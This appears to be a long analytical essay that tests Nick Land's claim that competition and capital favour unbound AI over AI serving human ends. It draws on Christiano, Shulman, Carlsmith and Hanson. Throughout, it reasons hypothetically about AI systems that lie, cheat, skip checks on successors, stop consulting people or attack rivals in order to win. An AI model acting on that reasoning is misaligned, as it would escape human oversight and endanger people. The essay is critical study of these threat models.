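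"Capital Escapes" applies the idea of exit to capital. The owners of capital have a strong incentive to free it from the politics of any particular place, and the capital itself gives them growing resources to do so. Land asks readers to understand this before deciding whether they approve, and he thinks the left has generally understood it better than the right. If a country taxes factories heavily, companies build their next factories elsewhere. The government knows this and lowers the tax, so the threat of exit can restrain politics even when no capital moves.

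There is good evidence that something like this happens. *Capital's global rule*, an article on law and global markets, describes how private parties choose the legal systems whose rules, taxes and regulators suit them, and argues that this weakens a democracy's ability to govern itself through law. But the article also describes the legal "coding" of capital, which counts against Land. A share or a patent is valuable only because some court will enforce the claim it represents, so its owner can swap one state's courts for another's but can't do without courts.

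Ross Ulbricht tried to leave states behind altogether. Farrell recounts in *No Exit Opportunities* that Ulbricht ran the Silk Road drug market on the dark web under the name Dread Pirate Roberts, and that in October 2012 he was assigning his users readings from the anarchist libertarian Murray Rothbard. He promised them purely voluntary dealings outside the state. The FBI arrested him a year later, and a court sentenced him to life in prison, where he remained until a president pardoned him in 2025.

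Land's better explanation of why politics fails, given in the interview with Lê, is that governments compete with one another. He says that capitalism basically exploits coordination problems, situations in which several parties would all gain by holding back but none can trust the rest to do so. His example is northern Italy, where the city states could not agree on what they wanted. An engineer with a new weapon could walk from one city to the next until he found a buyer, and the other cities then had to keep up whether or not they liked the new technology. On this account, capital escapes political control because the governments that might control it are rivals. This is the argument about the two mills, applied to states instead of firms.

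### Politics as a Friendly AI project

Lê then says that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence, politics is the Friendly AI project, because politics is the attempt to make that intelligence serve human purposes. He counts social democracy and fascism as attempts to subordinate capitalism, and communism as an attempt to abolish it. Land replies that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing".

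Lê thinks politics can speed capitalism up or slow it down, but can't change its course. In his view, every agent with goals uses means and learns from competition, so capitalism in this broad sense is a condition of acting at all, and no government can really threaten it. Land objects that this confidence ruined libertarianism. Libertarians understood what would work, in his opinion, but politics pushed them to the margins anyway, and governments all over the world spend the output of capitalism on social projects rather than reinvesting it in production. Land says that anyone who believes capitalism must win because nothing else makes sense is "in some sense deluded".

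Land also concedes that ordinary property exists by permission of a political authority that could withdraw it. He says capital needs what Yarvin calls sovereign property, which depends on no higher power because its owner can defend it. Yarvin's model was a state that is itself a company and has its own means of defence. Land doesn't think Yarvin got everything right, but he insists that a theory of capitalism as something that really exists must explain how capitalism is "able to defend itself politically".

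This is a large admission, because if capital has to secure itself politically, exit is not enough and the outcome depends on who controls armies and courts. *Capital Markets and Financial Politics* (Roe, 2011) makes a similar claim from conventional legal scholarship, that capital markets function only where political institutions support them. Lê asks whether sovereign property is therefore a fourth Friendly AI project. Land says it isn't, because Yarvin meant it to remove the last authority over capital. That may be so, but nobody has built Yarvin's company-state, and Land needs the proposal because capital is not yet safe from politics.

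Land's remarks on China point the same way. He says the Chinese state was for a long time extremely good at preventing capitalism, and that it took a century of foreign humiliation to break its hold. If the West collapsed and China dominated the world "with competition off", he expects that its government would contain capital again. So he accepts that containment could work if rivalry between states ended. (Whether anyone could end it is a question for later.)

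Land's reply is theological. Calvinists believe that God has already settled the future, yet they still have to act as though it were open. Land sees capitalism the same way. He thinks capital might still fail when viewed from within history but has already won when viewed from outside it, and he considers the outside view stronger. This gives us no reason to believe his forecast, because we could know that capital has already won only if we already knew that it was going to win. Our evidence comes from within history, where Land says the matter is undecided.

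### Customers, owners and tax collectors

People draw something out of the loop for their own purposes in at least three places. One is the sale of the mill's cloth. If nobody wants the cloth, the mill's owner will go bankrupt, however advanced the looms are. Improvements get funded only when they lead to something a buyer will pay for, and most of the buyers at the end of the chain are people buying things for themselves.

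Land has considered this. In "Monkey Business" he describes capitalism as disguised as a better way of satisfying ordinary human concerns, and elsewhere he mocks critics who look at trashy consumer goods and see the nature of capitalism, when they should see what capitalism has learned about apes. In plainer terms, consumers are a source of funds, and firms give them what they want because that is how to get the funds. But this is also what a Friendly AI researcher would like to hear. A system that can grow only by giving people what they will pay for is partly bound to human ends, whatever its deeper tendency. (It is bound badly, since people without money don't count, and people with money buy cigarettes.)

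Land's argument would be stronger if he said that human customers are temporary. Firms already sell a great deal to other firms. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann analysed a model economy in which workers get only what they need to keep working and everything else goes back into production. The model is consistent, and its economy grows as fast as its technology permits. So an economy without human luxuries is at least coherent, and if machines replaced the workers, it would not need to produce human necessities either. Land is right that the logic of markets doesn't rule this out, but he still has to explain how we would get there from an economy where human spending pays for most of the machines.

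Owners consume too. Lê says that competition compels producers to reinvest the vast bulk of their profits, but big companies often don't. The economist William Lazonick found that several hundred large American companies spent 91% of their profits between 2003 and 2012 on dividends and share buybacks. This figure overstates how much money is diverted from investment, because firms pay for much of their research before they count their profits, and shareholders can put the money into other companies. Even so, these companies were far from reinvesting all their profits. One reason, which a more competitive market would not remove, is that investors buy a share because they expect it to pay them, or to pay whoever buys it from them. If everyone knew that a company would never pay its shareholders anything, its shares would be worth nothing.

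Land can answer that it takes only one owner who never cashes in. This argument has the same strengths as the one about a single unbound AI among bound ones. Such an owner would gradually become richer than the others if nobody taxed the fortune, broke it up or inherited it. Human owners die and leave their fortunes to their children, but an AI that owned itself would not have this problem. The argument about capital therefore again works best if we already assume the machines it was supposed to lead to.

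The remaining possible check on capital is the state, which in rich countries takes around a third of national output in tax and regulates much of the rest. Land acknowledges this. In *The Thirst for Annihilation*, his early book on Georges Bataille, he wrote that there had never been capitalism "as an achieved system", because politics had always restrained competition (quoted in Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology*). More than thirty years later, he told Lê that governments squander what capitalism produces. He argues that containing capitalism is costly, and that states which do it too much lose to others. Lenin had to allow markets again after the revolution, and Deng Xiaoping did so on a much larger scale, because the alternative was hunger and defeat by other countries.

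Those examples are good evidence that a state can't abolish markets and stay competitive, but not that it can't tax and regulate them. Both the Soviet and the Chinese party kept political control when they let markets in, and Land himself says that the Chinese party could still tear the whole thing down. The record of social democracy is worse for his argument. If capitalism is an AI and politics is the attempt to make it friendly, then people have held this AI partly to human purposes for generations, while it grew enormously. The comparison shouldn't reassure anyone too much, since capitalism has so far moved slowly enough for parliaments to just about keep up. But Land chose to treat the two cases as alike, and the history of capitalism is better evidence for partial control than for inevitable escape.

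Land seems to have felt this himself, though he wanted capital to win and had watched the contest closely for decades. He tells Lê that neoreaction began in despair because politics seemed to be destroying capitalism, and he spent years afraid that capital was losing. He now thinks the despair was a bit overstated, and mentions that we have language models.

### Intelligence or profit

Even if Land is right and capital does escape, we still have to ask what it selects for. In the mills, it seemed to select for better technology, because the owner with the better looms made more money. Lê lists lower costs, cheaper goods and higher profits together, as signs of the same improvement. But only higher profits help a firm to survive, and there are many ways to increase them without lowering costs or making goods cheaper.

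P2P Foundation's *Capital as Capture from the Future* describes one from Timothy Mitchell's history of fossil fuels, in which the owners and their allies grew rich through "strategic sabotage" of the energy supply. The term comes from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who used it for businesses that hold back output to keep prices up. These owners made money by making the system work less well. A firm can also buy its rivals, lobby for a rule that excludes them, or move its profits to a country with lower taxes. An e-flux essay on the book *Exocapitalism* describes capital as "arbitrage all the way down", arbitrage being profit from price differences between markets. According to the essay, capital favours software over physical goods because physical goods bring wages, fixed costs and problems of scale. Land would welcome the move into software, but a price gap can yield very large profits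 without anything improving.

Land would probably answer that these tricks last only while something shelters them from competition. A cartel that restricts oil gives others a reason to invest in solar panels, and over a long enough period the better technology may win, as it often does. But every firm would like a monopoly, since that is the most profitable position it can have, and some firms keep one for decades. Competition tends to favour better technology only while it lasts, and Land can't infer from competition alone that it will last.

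So capital selects for profit, and for intelligence where intelligence is profitable. This is a problem for Land's argument on its own terms. A company that only made its AI more intelligent, with no product and no prospect of one, would run out of money. To survive in a market, an AI has to earn money, which takes time away from improving itself. Land made the same complaint about the paperclip maximiser. By his definition, an AI that serves profit is a bound intelligence. Capital would select against Pythia, as it does against a machine that keeps grandmothers company for free, because neither earns money.

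A Friendly AI would lose just as surely to a profitable machine as to an unbound one. But if capital does the selecting, what an AI has to give up to be good for people depends on what people, firms and governments will pay for, and that can vary a great deal from one market to another.

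## What it costs an AI to serve human ends

Customers and governments can make being good to people less of a disadvantage for an AI, but Land's premise 3 is that it is always some disadvantage. The fitness cost of a goal is the growth or competitive strength that a system gives up by holding it. Land's argument requires that human values have a fitness cost, which is easy to believe, and that this cost recurs, because a one-time loss may do surprisingly little harm.

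The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates this reason to doubt that human values can compete from two others. One is that people will be poor workers compared with advanced AI. Carlsmith agrees that they will be, at almost every kind of work. But a parent who is bad at fighting can still hire a security guard to protect their children, and an AI could work for human values in the same way. The other reason is that engineers may find it hard to aim an AI at anything as vague as goodness. Even if they succeed, the question remains whether wanting what people want would hold the AI back.

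### When a cost compounds

Imagine that a bound and an unbound system start with equal resources and both grow exponentially, the unbound one at a rate of *g* a year and the bound one at *g* − *c*. After *t* years, the bound system has e^(−*ct*) times as much as its rival. The common growth rate *g* cancels out. The bound system's share of their combined resources is

e^(−*ct*) / (1 + e^(−*ct*)),

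which starts at one half and falls toward zero for any *c* above zero.

If *c* is 1%, the bound system holds about 27% of the total after 100 years and about 0.7% after 500. A smaller *c* only slows the decline. At 0.1%, the share takes 1,000 years to fall to 27%. For the AI described earlier, which spent a tenth of its effort on people, *c* was about 7%.

Now suppose the bound system loses a tenth of its resources at the start and afterwards grows as fast as its rival. It has 0.9 units for every unit the rival has, or about 47% of the total, and it keeps that share permanently. That is not a defeat, so Land's conclusion depends heavily on whether the loss recurs.

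The outcome also depends on how long the contest lasts, because a recurring cost is dangerous only if it has time to add up. Its total effect depends on the product *ct*. A cost of 1% a year for ten years leaves the bound system with a little over 47%, much like the single loss of a tenth.

An AI can use resources to serve people every year, forever, without its disadvantage compounding. Suppose a bound system and its rival start with equal resources and grow at 10% a year, except that the bound system uses a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of its starting resources, to look after people. That amount soon becomes trivial relative to the system's size. In the long run the bound system has 90% of what its rival has, as if it had lost a tenth of its resources on the first day. (In general it falls short by a fraction *k*/*g*, where *k* is the yearly amount as a fraction of its starting resources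 and *g* is the growth rate.) The disadvantage compounds only if the amount grows along with the system, as it would if people expected a constant share of everything the AI produced.

A one-time delay does more harm the faster the systems grow. If both systems double every year and the bound one starts a year late, it will always have half as much as its rival, or a third of the total. If they double every month, the same delay leaves it with about one part in four thousand. Anyone who expects a very fast intelligence explosion should therefore worry about even a single pause.

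The bound system can still grow richer as its share falls. If its rival grows at 5% a year and it grows at 4%, then after 500 years it holds only 0.7% of the total but has almost 500 million times what it started with. That would be enough to support a great deal of human happiness, provided the rival left it alone.

### Competing first and spending later

The obvious reply to Land's complaint about the paperclip maximiser is that it can make its paperclips later. Any agent that cares about the distant future can use this strategy, called deferral: compete exactly as a pure maximiser would until its position is safe, then pursue its own values. While it defers, the agent invests as much as its rival does, so *c* is close to zero.

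Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, works through an extreme case in which two neighbouring civilisations begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians don't have to stop to make anyone happy until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, so the Locusts need not win just because they never stop.

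Both civilisations would expand using self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build copies of themselves and send the copies onward. Each probe would need an AI, astronomical records and an enormous library of technical information. Instructions to pursue welfare eventually, or to obey orders that follow behind the frontier, might add one part in a billion to this data. The data would make up only a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow travel by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind, which is less than the difference made by ordinary variation in the distances between stars.

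Even if these guesses were wrong by a factor of a million, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light years behind, a fraction of the width of our galaxy. Shulman accepts that any penalty would be fatal if there were unlimited space to colonise, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away so quickly that probes could reach only those within some billions of light years. In the growth model, *c* is slightly above zero but *ct* stays small, because the race has to end. Land's argument works only if the race lasts much longer than physics seems to allow.

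The Eudaimonians would not have to wait until the very end, either. The first commenter on the post pointed out that they could start using a star system once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race, but warned that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That reply is fair if engineers know how to give a machine lasting goals, as we have assumed.

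It follows that a Friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser might behave in almost the same way for a very long time, perhaps millions of years. Both would try to get more computers, capture more of the sun's energy and send probes to other stars as soon as possible. They would differ later, in what they built with those resources. Selection acts on what systems do, so it would barely favour either one while they behaved alike.

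### Stealing the maximiser's strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a more general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

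The assumption supports a simple argument that the researcher Jessica Taylor had made. Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources, an unaligned AI controls 1%, and the people are divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and people as a whole should keep about 99% of the future. Land would have to explain why the groups couldn't copy the AI. Saying that the AI is ruthless or clever wouldn't be enough, because on this assumption the groups have equally clever AIs of their own.

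Christiano makes the assumption for the sake of argument and lists ways it could fail. People may not know how to align AI, in which case they have no trustworthy AI to copy the strategy with. Values may drift as each generation of AI builds the next. Human bodies are fragile, so people can't copy a strategy that would make the world unlivable for them. In the comments he adds that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

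People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does. Christiano thinks this gives the AI only a one-time advantage, even though impatient people go on spending every year. To follow his reasoning, we can think of each person's wealth as two funds, one for the near future and one for the distant future. People spend the first fund, but the second can grow as fast as anything the AI owns. If the second fund held half the money, people would start with half as much long-run influence as they could have had, but they would not lose more of it each year.

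Wei Dai, another researcher, replied in the comments that even a one-time loss could deprive us of much of the universe's potential value. He is right that it could, and people who later came to care about the distant future would have reason to regret it. But Land's complaint is different. If impatience left human values with a third of the future instead of half, competition would have made the future worse without defeating Friendly AI.

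Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false, and he worries most about systems like Shulman's Locusts. Such a system might arrive in a new galaxy and burn nearly everything there to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser and a Friendly AI would both want to avoid wasting so much material, so they could agree not to do it. No such agreement is possible with the Locusts, because they would lose nothing they care about by burning the galaxy.

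Shulman had considered this kind of waste, and he expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources for speed too at first, whenever doing so increased the total they could eventually use. They would cut back as the reachable universe filled up and extra speed gained them less. So the Locusts would have an advantage only where the territory gained by burning resources was worth less to the Eudaimonians than the resources themselves. The size of that advantage depends on the physics of space travel, on which Carlsmith says he is no expert.

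It also depends on whether the Eudaimonians could defend what they had. Carlsmith describes, with apparent amusement, meeting people who feel sure that defence has the advantage in space warfare. If they are wrong, a civilisation that devoted its resources to happiness would be an easy target. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locust-like systems entirely unrestrained would reduce the expected value of the future by about 20%, and added that serious precautions would be necessary if defence proved too weak. By this one person's estimate, the future would still keep most of its expected value.

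If attack has the advantage, a Friendly AI that defers helping people so that it can improve itself may never get around to helping them, like the mill owner who kept putting off his country house. It would still want to help, but people would be no better off than under an unbound intelligence. Deferral is therefore an answer to Land only if the competition ends or if there is some territory that a rival can't profitably attack.

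### Costs that will not wait

A paperclip maximiser can go a billion years without making a paperclip and lose very little by its own standards. People can't wait that long, so a Friendly AI has to use some of its resources for them while it is still competing.

An AI that has expanded beyond the Earth should need only a fairly small share of its resources to provide food, shelter and medicine for the people now alive. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI could leave the Earth alone and still collect almost all of that light. In the growth model, providing for people takes a fixed amount of resources each year. That amount shrinks as a share of the AI's total unless people's numbers or expectations grow as fast as the AI does.

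Protecting people from an enemy is harder. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans among the disadvantages that good values might have. A rival with no people to look after could release a pathogen or poison the air without harming itself. As the rival grows, its weapons improve, and the Friendly AI has to devote more resources to shielding bodies that are no tougher than before. This burden therefore does recur, at least while people live within reach of the rival.

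Most people also want some say in what is done for them, and asking them takes time. If each round of self-improvement takes a day and people take a week to approve the result, an AI that must wait for approval completes one round for every eight that its unbound rival completes. The gap widens as AI gets faster, because people still need a week to decide. No other disadvantage of serving people seems likely to grow so quickly.

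Wei Dai made a version of this argument against Christiano, saying that respecting what users want in the short term is in basic tension with competing successfully in the long term. Users make mistakes, so an AI that defers to them will do worse than one that works out their real goals and pursues those directly. For example, users might fail to understand a subtle strategy and so fail to copy it, which would undermine strategy-stealing.

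Christiano answered that the wishes he had in mind were broad, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI could act on a wish like that for years without asking again. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier proposals had used much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow wishes were for a step in training, and that the AI that people would actually use could judge what they would want on reflection.

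This reply removes most of the delay, but only because the AI predicts what people would say instead of asking them. Even if the predictions are excellent, people would have to trust them while the AI did things they couldn't follow, and checking whether the predictions deserved that trust would bring back some of the delay. A Friendly AI under severe competition may have to choose between consulting people properly and keeping up with its competitors.

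Moral limits on what the AI may do can also put it at a disadvantage. In Carlsmith's example, a paperclip maximiser that is willing to lie, cheat and steal faces an opponent that isn't. The opponent forgoes an advantage whenever one of these methods would have worked, which can happen repeatedly for as long as the contest lasts. It may also suffer the whole loss at once, if it refuses to launch a surprise attack that would have decided the contest. A single 10% loss does little harm, but a system that loses everything cannot make up the loss through later growth.

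Restraint also helps an agent compete, since others are more willing to deal with an agent that keeps its promises. An unbound intelligence could keep promises to protect its reputation, but its partners would have to worry that it would break one when that became more advantageous. The success of liberal societies against harsher rivals may offer some comfort, but Carlsmith warns that this evidence covers only about a hundred years and a few of the possible political strategies. It is even weaker evidence about competition among machines.

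An AI that serves human ends also needs resources to keep its goals from drifting. Shulman expects it to need few, because computers can compare spare copies of a program and use error-correcting codes, so accidental mutations should be far rarer than in living things. These methods work for a probe that is supposed to carry the same program for ever, but the AIs in Land's argument deliberately rewrite themselves. An error-correcting code can confirm that a copy matches the original, but it can't show whether a cleverer successor with a different design still cares about people.

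An AI that serves human ends has to check that each successor will serve them too, which takes work. Suppose that these checks make each round of improvement 5% longer, and that an equal rival skips them and doubles every year. After a century, the careful system has less than 4% of their combined total. Carlsmith raises this possibility when he mentions agents that don't mind what their "mind children" value and so avoid the work of controlling it.

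The rival in this example has an advantage because it is careless, not because it is unbound. An unbound intelligence that wanted its successors to remain unbound would have to check them too, since one of them might come to value making paperclips. Systems that don't care what they turn into, like the Gandhis who kept accepting stronger pills, avoid that work. But they would also have more accidents, because an unchecked successor may have faults unrelated to its values. Whether careful systems lose overall depends on how much more effort their checks take than the testing any competent designer would do. A general method for proving that a successor kept its goals might almost eliminate that extra effort, but nobody has one yet.

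### The cost of a goal that needs translating

Lumpenspace's 2026 defence of Land, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that a fixed goal puts an AI at some disadvantage even while it is competing. Its main claim is that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete in complicated environments, goals whose pursuit naturally involves gaining intelligence, options and a better picture of the world have a systematic advantage over goals whose pursuit doesn't. This is more careful than Land's claim, since an advantage doesn't guarantee a win.

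Under the heading "The Compute Penalty Of A Dumb Goal", Lumpenspace objects to the common assumption that an AI can keep a goal such as making paperclips without using extra compute. On this argument, the AI must learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals while keeping its concept of a paperclip coherent. It must go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training. It must also refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

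The most distinctive part of the burden is keeping the concept of the goal coherent. We think of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire. A far more intelligent AI might describe the world in terms that include neither wire nor bending, and it would then have to work out which patterns in its new description counted as paperclips. Lumpenspace calls this a translation layer, and thinks an AI with one may lose to an AI that deals directly with "what is actually there".

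Human values seem to need much more translation than paperclips do, because "person", "consent" and "happiness" are hard to define even in our current ontology. If the penalty is real, it should be larger for a Friendly AI than for lumpenspace's paperclip maximiser.

The post doesn't estimate the penalty, though, and there are reasons to think it is small. One is that an AI can put off most of the translation. A paperclip maximiser doesn't need to know exactly what a paperclip is while it gathers energy. It could keep a few paperclips and a record of its original concept, and use them to work out what a paperclip is when it is ready to make more. Shulman's probes could do something similar, since they might carry only an instruction to obey later orders.

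A Friendly AI's rivals also have concepts to translate. Land's unbound intelligence aims to increase its own intelligence, and both "its own" and "intelligence" may need reinterpreting as it learns. If it splits into a million copies that start to differ, it will have to decide which of them count as itself. If it can get better at mathematics only by getting worse at strategy, it will have to decide whether that trade would make it more intelligent. Lumpenspace treats the pursuit of intelligence as though it needed no translation layer, but doesn't explain why.

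Lumpenspace considers a paperclip maximiser that defers its goal, doing science and hoarding computing power "for now". He accepts that such a system wouldn't need to value intelligence for its own sake, but replies that selection also tests whether a system's motives hold up under reflection, changes of ontology and surprises.

The AI's motives might not hold up, but that would be a failure to keep the goal, not a disadvantage of having it. A paperclip maximiser whose motives changed halfway through could still win, though it would no longer be a paperclip maximiser. If it spent resources to prevent the change, it would be using them to guard against drift, which we have already counted. The reply is therefore another reason to expect drift to be a serious problem, but it doesn't show that carrying a goal is a separate disadvantage.

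However, a Friendly AI can't put off all of its translation. If it runs detailed simulations of human minds to plan, it needs to work out whether the simulations are people before it deletes them. If someone offers to replace a patient's neurons with electronic parts, it needs to work out whether the patient would survive. Such questions arise while the AI is competing, and it may face them again each time its ontology changes. It has this extra work because it refuses to harm people on the way to its goal, a constraint that a paperclip maximiser doesn't have.

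### What people would lose by waiting

A Friendly AI could avoid nearly all of these recurring burdens by postponing more of its service to human ends. It could stop consulting people, use whatever means worked, and leave undecided who counts as a person. It could even let everyone die and create new people later from its records. Such an AI would compete about as well as any paperclip maximiser, and if it won, it might fill the galaxies with happy lives.

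Few people would call an AI friendly if it put off serving human ends until long after they had died. Shulman's Eudaimonians can wait because they want there to be many good lives and don't seem to mind whose lives they are or when people live them. Some moral philosophers have similar values, but most people want to go on living, see their children grow up and have some control over what happens to them. An AI can't give them these things a billion years after their deaths. The long agreement between a Friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser also looks less reassuring because they might agree on turning most of the Earth into computers.

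A more humane plan would set aside enough for the people now alive and defer everything else. The AI would give up only the Earth and its sunlight, a tiny part of the solar system's resources, and could compete as hard as it liked elsewhere. It would still have to protect the people on Earth and refuse methods that endangered them.

But the competition would probably start on Earth, where people already occupy much of the good land and use most of the electricity. While both AIs were confined to one planet, the resources reserved for people would be a large part of what they were competing for. If they were also growing quickly at that stage, even a short delay for people's sake could leave the Friendly AI permanently behind.

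## What competition rewards: Land compared with Robin Hanson

Land's premise 2 is that an intelligence gains capability fastest by working on its own improvement, and he assumes that the most capable will win. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been forecasting evolution among future minds since the early 1990s. He agrees with Land that competition will change what our descendants value, perhaps beyond recognition. But he forecasts that the winners will be the minds that multiply, and that they will be only as intelligent as they need to be to do so.

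Hanson is an odd figure even among futurists. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on one of his books, lists his doctorate in economics, his master's degree in physics, and his work for NASA and Lockheed. It also quotes his colleague Bryan Caplan, who says he usually reacts to Hanson's latest research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

### Minds that can be copied

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that engineers learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they learn to write an intelligent program from scratch. They would model each small unit of the brain and its connections, then run the whole model without understanding how it thinks. The result, which Hanson called an upload, would act like the original person and could do that person's job. Anyone with the hardware could make another copy, which would be ready to work at once, and no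 one would have to pay to raise or train it.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Suppose she has no strong feelings about having more people like her around, and someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy will start with nothing, and may even owe money for its hardware. She agrees if she expects it to earn enough for a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, and each one lowers the wages of contract lawyers. She stops when the wage reaches the lowest income she thinks a copy could happily live on. Most uploads might find this repellent and refuse, but that would hardly affect the wage, because a few who accept could fill the profession. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

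Values would change very fast in such a world, because new ones would not have to arise first. The first uploads would already include a few capable people who enjoyed being alive even when life was hard, and they would be the ones who multiplied. Lenders would speed this up by seeking them out as the people most likely to repay.

Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour the lineage that earns the highest long-term return on everything it invests in, including copies, skills and leisure. An upload who copies herself wildly because she likes the company will be numerous for a while, but her lineage will eventually fall behind in both wealth and population. An upload who is too reluctant to copy herself will also lose. Successful uploads would still rest as much as productivity required, but they would give up "frills". They would also mind death less. If a new copy would probably go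 broke and lose its hardware, but might make a fortune, the successful kind of upload would take the chance, because she would regard the probable death as not much worse than forgetting a party because she was too drunk.

Hanson expanded this scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is short for emulation, his later word for an upload. Competition among copies again drives wages down toward the cost of keeping an em running, and most ems spend most of their time working. In a talk of the same name, Hanson said that experienced AI researchers typically told him their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. At that rate, reaching it would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster, and by training neural networks instead of scanning brains. Hanson's timetable therefore looks badly wrong, but his argument about copying still applies,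 because a trained AI is software that its owner can copy as easily as an em.

### The race between the stars

Hanson's clearest reasoning about selection is in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a paper on interstellar colonisation. Several astronomers had already made evolutionary arguments on the subject and reached comforting conclusions. Michael Papagiannis, for instance, argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson used an economic model instead of this kind of intuition and got nearly the opposite result.

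In the model, space is mostly empty, with occasional oases such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. The colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and how far the seeds fly, and how tough to make them, since dust and cosmic rays destroy many. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.

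Let *R* be the resources a colony can spend on seeds when it launches them, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the flight. Then each colony delivers on average

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

surviving seeds. If a seed flies a distance *x*, and a whole generation takes a time *T*, counting both the stay and the flight, the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*.

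The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a colony that stays for 100 years can launch 1,000 seeds, which fly 100 light years at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives, so *G* is 100. The lineage advances 100 light years every 300 years, a third of the speed of light. Other colonists leave after 70 years, when they can launch only 100 seeds. Ten survive, which is more than enough to continue the lineage, and it gets ahead because each generation takes only 270 years. A third group leaves after 40 years with ten seeds, of which one survives. Its average speed is about 42% of the speed of light. If everything else stays the same, nobody can leave much earlier without their lineage dying out.

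So whenever *G* is above 1, colonists can trade spare descendants for speed. Those who do pull ahead, and soon the frontier consists of their descendants. They can keep making this trade until *G* falls to 1. The frontier therefore ends up with the strategy that makes *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G* at least 1. Colonies there put enormous effort into launching seeds, and on average one seed from each colony survives.

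Using more resources for expansion helps a lineage only if it raises the average speed the lineage can sustain, so the winner isn't necessarily whoever uses the most, as people sometimes summarise the result. For example, if the risk of destruction per light year is constant, making a seed twice as hard to destroy replaces *A* with its square root. A colony that had to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to arrive would need only a million of the harder ones, and would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each.

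Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind still have the preferences that kept their ancestors at the front, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build something lasting. Hanson thought this might explain why the sky looks empty. A wave of colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago, taken whatever supported rapid growth, and left most of the starlight unused.

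Hanson put the point more simply in his essay *The Great Filter*, where he wrote that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered. In the 1998 model, this conclusion depends on colonists' values varying or mutating, colonies being free to act on them, and the process running for long enough. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so selection acts over many generations. Colonists who crossed vast distances in a single flight would go through few generations and would probably arrive with much the same values they set out with.

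There is also room behind the frontier for colonists who lose the race. On a mailing list in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might affect large regions only at their borders, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. He describes a related gap as perhaps the most serious in his paper. Slower waves of colonists, with quite different preferences, could follow the first and use what it left. A second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume. If some of those slower colonists cared about human beings, they would still have a great deal of the universe.

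### Two kinds of Darwinism

Like Land, Hanson doesn't think good intentions can exempt anyone from selection. Hanson (2003) wrote in a mailing-list post that, without unified control over the universe, the only natural preferences are those that result in the most progeny, whatever else they lead to. This seems close to Land's view in "Hell-Baked".

Hanson's competitors are lineages, such as an upload and her copies or a star colony and its seeds. Natural selection is easiest to apply to cases like these, where there are many competitors and the offspring resemble their parents. Land usually has in mind either a single intelligence that keeps rewriting itself or capitalism as a whole. If only three such intelligences existed, the winner might simply have started first or been the luckiest, so we could infer little from its victory about which goals competition favours.

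The competitors might also be parts of AIs rather than whole AIs. Anthony Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, observes that software consists of parts that can be kept or replaced separately. When a better theorem prover appears, every system that can get it drops the old one. In his example, three AIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, swap so many improvements that it stops making sense to count the AIs. In that case "the bound AI lost" might not describe anything that happened, since a concern for people could spread with the parts it came with, or disappear from a system that otherwise did well.

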